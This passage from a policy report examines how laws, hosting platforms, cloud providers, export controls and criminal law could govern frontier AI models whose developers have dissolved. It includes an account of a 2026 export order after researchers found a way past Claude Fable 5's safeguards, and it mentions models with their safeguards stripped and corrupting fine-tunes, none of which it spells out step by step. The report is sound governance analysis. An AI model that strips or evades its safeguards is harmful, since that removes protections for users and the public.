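New York's disclosure rule comes closest to dealing with this, because a change in a model's ownership triggers a new statement. But only large frontier developers have to file, so a buyer that hasn't trained a model can argue that the duty doesn't apply to it. The penalty clause is broader, referring to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines. The state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act and could try to use that wording to cover buyers, though it should expect a court challenge.

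In Europe, a buyer that resells the model under its own name meets only part of the definition of a provider, because it didn't develop the model or have it developed. If the old company had already released the model, the buyer also isn't placing it on the market for the first time. The Commission would have a better argument that the buyer is a provider if the model had been cancelled before release, because the buyer's release would then be the first.

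European law is clearer about a company that builds a product on someone else's model. The company is responsible for the product but usually not for the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, an exception applies if the original developer explicitly excluded use in the EU. A company that brings the model into the EU anyway then becomes its provider. Oddly, this means that once a developer has shut down, perhaps nobody in Europe takes on the provider's duties for its model unless the developer had tried to keep the model out.

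The gap for buyers would be the easiest of these to close. California could extend the definition of a frontier developer to anyone who acquires a frontier model's weights and offers the model to others. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Its instructions focus on keeping up with the technology, but buyers who can offer a frontier model without training one seem well within the review's purpose.

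### Whether thresholds are worth keeping

To cover a former employee's $1,300 run, a legislature would have to lower the threshold to around 4 × 10²⁰ operations. That threshold would also cover thousands of hobbyists and many of the independent safety researchers who depend on cheap fine-tuning. Regulators would receive far more paperwork than they could read, nearly all of it about harmless models.

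*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that compute is currently the best first filter because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A test of dangerous abilities would be more direct, but it needs a trained model and someone competent to run it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny, which makes occasional false alarms tolerable. Researchers can also calculate a model's training compute before renting any chips, so those below the threshold know in advance that the law doesn't apply to them.

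The problem is that a given capability takes less and less computing to reach. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that better methods halve the computing needed about every eight months, a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 a year. At that rate, the computing needed for a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would drop below the EU's 10²⁵ presumption in about 27 months. After 32 months, or four halvings, it would be about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the amount used to train Llama 3.1 70B. At October's prices, the cost would have fallen from roughly $300 million to $19 million.

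That estimate covers 2012 to 2023, and the rate may well be higher now. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that initial training accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training, text written by other models, and distillation, and the rules often don't count the computing these methods use. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to JD Supra, but the amended version dropped that provision.

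Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also argues that a fixed limit gives developers a reason to stay just under it instead of reducing risk. Cohere sells AI models and has an interest in lighter rules, but developers do have this incentive.

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The European Commission can already designate a dangerous model below 10²⁵ FLOP, and must adjust the threshold as technology changes. The EU's design is better because the regulator can respond to a model's abilities without extending every duty to every small developer.

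Training-compute thresholds are still a sensible way to choose which active companies to watch. They are much less useful for deciding whether an abandoned model is safe to leave alone, because its training compute stays the same while other people learn to get more out of it. Lowering the threshold would not make a dissolved company report, because nobody is left to file the reports.

### Congress and the state laws

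A federal law could replace the state laws before any of them has been tested in court. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the department would have to win in court.

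In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal version, which state attorneys general could still enforce. Fines could reach $1 million a day, but the main duties would again fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum.

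The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft, followed in July and proposed audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By mid-September, no AI safety bill had enough support for a vote by the full House or Senate (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax".

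Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill would have to survive Trump's veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this will produce lighter rules, but it could just as easily produce no federal rules.

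The "kill switch" bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran might help with abandoned models. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. If the department could send that order to whoever was running the model, it could act even after the developer had gone.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft would also leave states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. State rules on chatbots, for example, could still bind a company that bought its model at auction. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, those rules might apply to the new owner of a failed developer's model more easily than the federal law, which is written for developers.

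## Controls that work without a responsible developer

When a developer has dissolved or lost control of its model, the authorities can still act on the website that offers the file, the data centre that runs it or the person who uses it. Most of these controls exist for other reasons, such as stopping piracy or fraud, so they address some problems with orphaned models better than others.

### Hosting platforms

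A hosting platform can delete a model from its own site, block downloads, put an adult-content label on the page or suspend the uploader. Copyright takedown notices have to come from whoever owns the rights, so they stop when a developer dissolves and nobody buys its rights. A platform can still enforce its own content rules without the developer, because any user can report a model and staff can remove it.

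Hugging Face bans, among other things, illegal material, malicious software and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Removing a model's safeguards evidently does not break the site's rules by itself. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that the site had flagged only about one in six uncensored models, and flagging a model does not remove it. The account with 936 repackaged copies has vanished, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face removed it or its owner deleted it.

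Hugging Face has acted against individual models. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open-weight model on posts from 4chan's politics board and uploaded the result, GPT-4chan, to the site. Hugging Face first restricted access and then blocked downloads. It needed no court order or copyright claim to do this, but people who already had the file kept sharing it elsewhere.

GitHub's controls mostly affect the tools around a model. The site blocks ordinary files above 100 megabytes, and the weights of Llama 3.1 70B are about 1,400 times that size, so people store weights elsewhere and use GitHub for code and links. GitHub allows security tools that could help attackers or defenders, but bans using its site to deliver an attack. It also bans projects designed to make sexual deepfakes without consent, but Wired reported in January 2025 that more than a dozen such programs were still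 on the site, some copied from projects GitHub had already disabled.

A ban on one site can also move models to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. By July, according to the news site 404 Media, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

European law gives platforms a reason to respond to complaints, since a host that knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability. But a model that could be misused is usually legal to host. An American or European notice has little force against a host in a country whose courts won't enforce it. A torrent has no host, and it keeps working as long as one person with a complete copy stays online.

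### Cloud providers

Storing a model is easy, but running or retraining a large one takes chips that many people have to rent. The cloud provider knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long. It can also see how much data moves in and out and how heavily the chips are used, which is often enough to tell a long training run from a chatbot answering customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that providers are therefore well placed to keep records, check what developers report and cut off customers who break the rules.

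It is much harder for a provider to tell whether a training run teaches a model medical terms or removes its safeguards. Contracts and privacy law often prevent staff from reading customers' files. Some chips, including the H100, can also encrypt a workload while it runs, so the data centre's operator can't read it.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule it issued in November 2026 imposes controls through chip sales. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres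 already supplying such computing to these companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that the US government uses for export control. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

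12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the speed Meta achieved, 760 chips would need more than a year to train Llama 3.1 70B, but they could finish the former employee's fine-tuning run of a billion tokens in about 37 minutes. A company that only wants to adapt an abandoned model can therefore stay far below the limit. The rule also doesn't apply to customers based in most other countries.

People can also get around identity checks by using someone else's account. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to access its AI service and produce harmful images. It later named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, whom it accused of taking part. Credentials that nobody cancels when a project closes could be used in the same way.

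People who own their hardware can fine-tune a model without an account with a provider. Tim Dettmers and colleagues showed in *QLoRA* (2023) that compressing a 65-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning makes it possible to use a single 48-gigabyte graphics card, which fits in a desktop computer. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a dataset as small as the insecure-code examples that corrupted GPT-4o takes about as much computing as one H100 does in 50 minutes. A slower card at home might take several hours, and no provider would see the work.

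Customer checks should work better on the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run them at home. Kimi K3, for example, needs 64 accelerators. But strict checks on every small rental would burden independent researchers and still miss models run on desktop computers.

### The export rule for model weights

Export controls can apply to the weights themselves, whoever holds them. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added some weights to the list of technology that needs a licence to leave the United States. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, describes the new category, 4E091, as covering closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and officials would normally refuse one unless the destination was in a group of allies that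 included Australia, Canada and France.

Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception to send weights to most places, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open ones. Since open models catch up within about a year, the control on each model was temporary, and an abandoned frontier model would soon have become exempt.

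While a model stayed in the category, the rule would have filled a gap in the AI laws. A liquidator who sold the model to a foreign buyer, or a former employee who carried it abroad on a drive, would have needed a licence even though neither had trained it. A thief would probably not have applied for one, but prosecutors could have charged the thief with an export offence without proving that the weights were a trade secret.

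Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. The November 2026 rule on data centres removed category 4E091.

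A close replacement seems unlikely. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the Trump administration's plan to export American AI, including models, to any country willing to join its alliance. The general export rules still require a licence for unpublished technology going to embargoed countries, sanctioned people or certain weapons programmes, and they let the Commerce Department impose a new licence requirement on a single company by letter.

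### Eighteen days under an export order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received one of these letters. Three days earlier, it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners who used it to defend their software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both versions, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

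Anthropic switched off both versions for everyone that evening. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export powers against a specific frontier model. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a separate order creating a voluntary scheme for vetting new models, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

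Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the view of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor software flaws. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. If those tests were sound, the order removed an ability that Anthropic's customers could easily get elsewhere, and no letter to an American company would have stopped them from getting it.

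The Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June by letting a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and on its release of the models. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days by the count in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms on ordinary programming work.

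The legal basis of the order was doubtful. The rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, but people who use Fable 5 receive its answers and never see its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. Officials could argue that a rival can copy some of a model's ability by collecting its answers, but that argument looks weak because the rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude compiled software, which can also be reverse-engineered with enough effort.

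On 23 June a legal technology company sued over the order. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover remote access.

A narrower order covering only the weights would have been easier to defend, because weights are clearly technology. Rozenshtein notes that it would have had almost no effect on the public, since the weights never left Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people who could have fixed the problem.

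The order worked because Anthropic could switch off the model for everyone, had staff available on a Friday evening and had too much to lose by ignoring a letter it thought was wrong. If thousands of people had had copies of Fable 5 on their own drives, the Commerce Department would have needed to find and write to each of them, and many would have been outside its reach. The repair also depended on the company, because its engineers trained the new filter. The filter runs alongside the model, so a leaked copy would not have included it.

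The "kill switch" bill has the same limit if, as CyberScoop describes it, the government would order frontier laboratories to install the switch themselves. Officials would have to give that order before a laboratory closed, because afterwards no staff would be left to install or operate the switch.

### Criminal law and liability

Fraud, hacking, threats and making weapons are crimes whichever model the offender uses, and whether or not the offender has an employer. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man with no technical background a suspended three-year sentence for using chatbots to help him make malicious software.

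In 2024 US federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator that anyone can run at home, to make obscene images of children. They could bring the case without help from the model's developer. But they learned of him because, they allege, he sent images to a boy on Instagram, which reported the account. If he had kept everything on his own computer, probably nobody would have known. A judge later dismissed the possession charge because the US Constitution protects some possession of obscene material at home, but let the other charges proceed.

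Criminal law usually takes effect after someone has caused harm or tried to, and only if the police can identify that person. A prison sentence may deter a fraudster who expects to be caught, but it does much less to deter someone in a country that won't extradite, or someone willing to die in an attack.

Victims can also sue for compensation, but a lone user seldom has enough money to pay for serious harm. A company that sells a product built on an abandoned model is a better target. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised product liability law that expressly covers software, including AI. Under it, a business that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's liability. A start-up that retrains a defunct company's medical model and sells it could therefore have to compensate an injured patient, even if the retraining took little computing.

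The EU law doesn't apply to free, open-source software that people supply outside a business, so it wouldn't cover a hobbyist who posts an altered model. It also covers only products that reach the market after 9 December. If the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, EU countries may set up a scheme to compensate victims, but they don't have to. A small levy on AI companies, paid while they are solvent, could fund such a scheme.

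### Defences that assume the model is already out

Some protections can limit the damage from misuse, such as the phone scams that Presser feared, without anyone having to find the model or its user. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Both banks therefore have a reason to delay a suspicious payment, and the delay works equally well whether the caller is a human, a commercial chatbot or a leaked model.

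Biology has a similar checkpoint. Someone who uses a model to design a dangerous protein still has to obtain the DNA, and many companies that make DNA to order check each request against a list of known threats. To test this screening, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used openly available AI tools to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins so that their genetic sequences looked unfamiliar (*Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, 2025). The screening software missed many of these sequences. After its makers updated it, it caught about 97% of those judged most likely to work.

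The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The remaining 3% also matters, because an attacker can keep trying. But the researchers repaired the defence without recalling any copies of the design tools, which would have been impossible. The larger weakness is that screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, since an attacker needs just one that doesn't.

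Restricting access to a strong model can weaken computer security, at least for a while, because defenders can use the model to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its partners for this purpose, but they and all other users lost access under the June order. Axios reports that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

These defences take time to build. If open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, banks, software makers and DNA suppliers have roughly that long to prepare after a new ability appears in a closed model and before anyone can download a model that has it. A leak of a frontier model would remove most of that time, so slowing leaks is worthwhile even if every model eventually becomes public.

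### Four cases

The table applies each control to four situations in which the original developer can't or won't act.

| Control | Leaked weights hosted abroad | Bankrupt company's model in a buyer's hands | Former employee fine-tuning at home | Unpublished dangerous finding held by a dispersed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removal | Applies in part: major sites can delete their copies, but torrents and some foreign hosts stay up | Does not apply: the buyer runs the model privately | Does not apply: nothing is on a platform | Does not apply: nothing is on a platform |
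| Cloud customer checks | Applies in part: people without enough chips have to rent them | Applies in part: the provider knows the buyer but has little reason to refuse it | Does not apply: the employee rents nothing | Does not apply: remembering a finding takes no chips |
| Export control | Does not apply: the file is already abroad | Applies in part: the Commerce Department can write to a US buyer, on disputed legal grounds | Does not apply: nothing crosses a border | Applies in part: telling a foreign national about some subjects needs a licence |
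| Criminal law and liability | Applies in part: it covers harmful users whom the police can find | Applies: the buyer has a name, an address and assets | Applies in part: it covers harmful use but seldom the fine-tuning itself | Applies in part: it covers helping with a crime, but not knowing how |
| Public defences | Applies: they work whoever runs the model | Applies: they work whoever owns the model | Applies: they work whether or not anyone knows about the fine-tuning | Applies in part: defenders can't prepare for a method nobody has told them about |

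"Applies in part" somewhat overstates how well cloud checks work on leaked weights. A group abroad could run a model as large as Kimi K3 on 64 chips, about a twelfth of the number that triggers the new US rule. The cloud provider might refuse the group under its own terms, but only if it recognised the model or had another reason for suspicion. The checks are much stronger against a group that wants to serve millions of users or train a successor.

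Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether export controls would restrain the buyer. If the Commerce Department can send Anthropic a letter, it can send one to an investment firm that has bought a frontier model at auction. But the June order concerned only foreign nationals, and it shut the model down for Americans too because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A buyer with a few dozen American corporate customers could check the nationality of their staff and keep providing the model, even if it had removed every safeguard. The department would also have to know about the sale, and nobody is required to tell it about a sale between two American companies.

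If the former employee posts the altered model on Hugging Face, the site can remove it, though other people may have copied it by then. If the original weights were stolen, trade secret law may make even private use unlawful. But an employee who started from a public model and keeps the result at home has probably done nothing wrong, and the same is true of most people who fine-tune models at home. Searching all their computers to find the rare dangerous model would be hard to justify.

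Export controls can still apply to a team's unpublished techniques after its laboratory closes, but they generally don't cover published information. Explaining a controlled technique to a foreign national who joined the team late might therefore need a licence, while posting it publicly might not. The exemption protects scientific openness and free speech, and narrowing it would affect far more harmless research than dangerous research. But it also makes export controls weakest when a finding is published, which is when it could spread furthest.

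Criminal law doesn't fill that gap. US law makes it an offence to teach people how to make certain weapons if the teacher intends the lesson to help with a violent crime or knows that a particular student plans to commit one. A researcher who publishes to warn the public has no such intent or knowledge.

The team could strengthen the last cell of the table by telling the right defenders. Publishing everything about the proteins that Wittmann and colleagues redesigned might have helped an attacker, but secrecy would have kept other scientists from checking the work. They gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that reviews each request for access, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to pay for this. The arrangement can therefore continue even if the researchers change jobs or Microsoft loses interest. For software flaws,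 the executive order of June 2026 provides for a government clearinghouse, in which Anthropic has promised to take part. A general method for stripping the safeguards from every major model would fit neither the nonprofit nor the clearinghouse, because it is not a biological threat and no single software maker can fix it.
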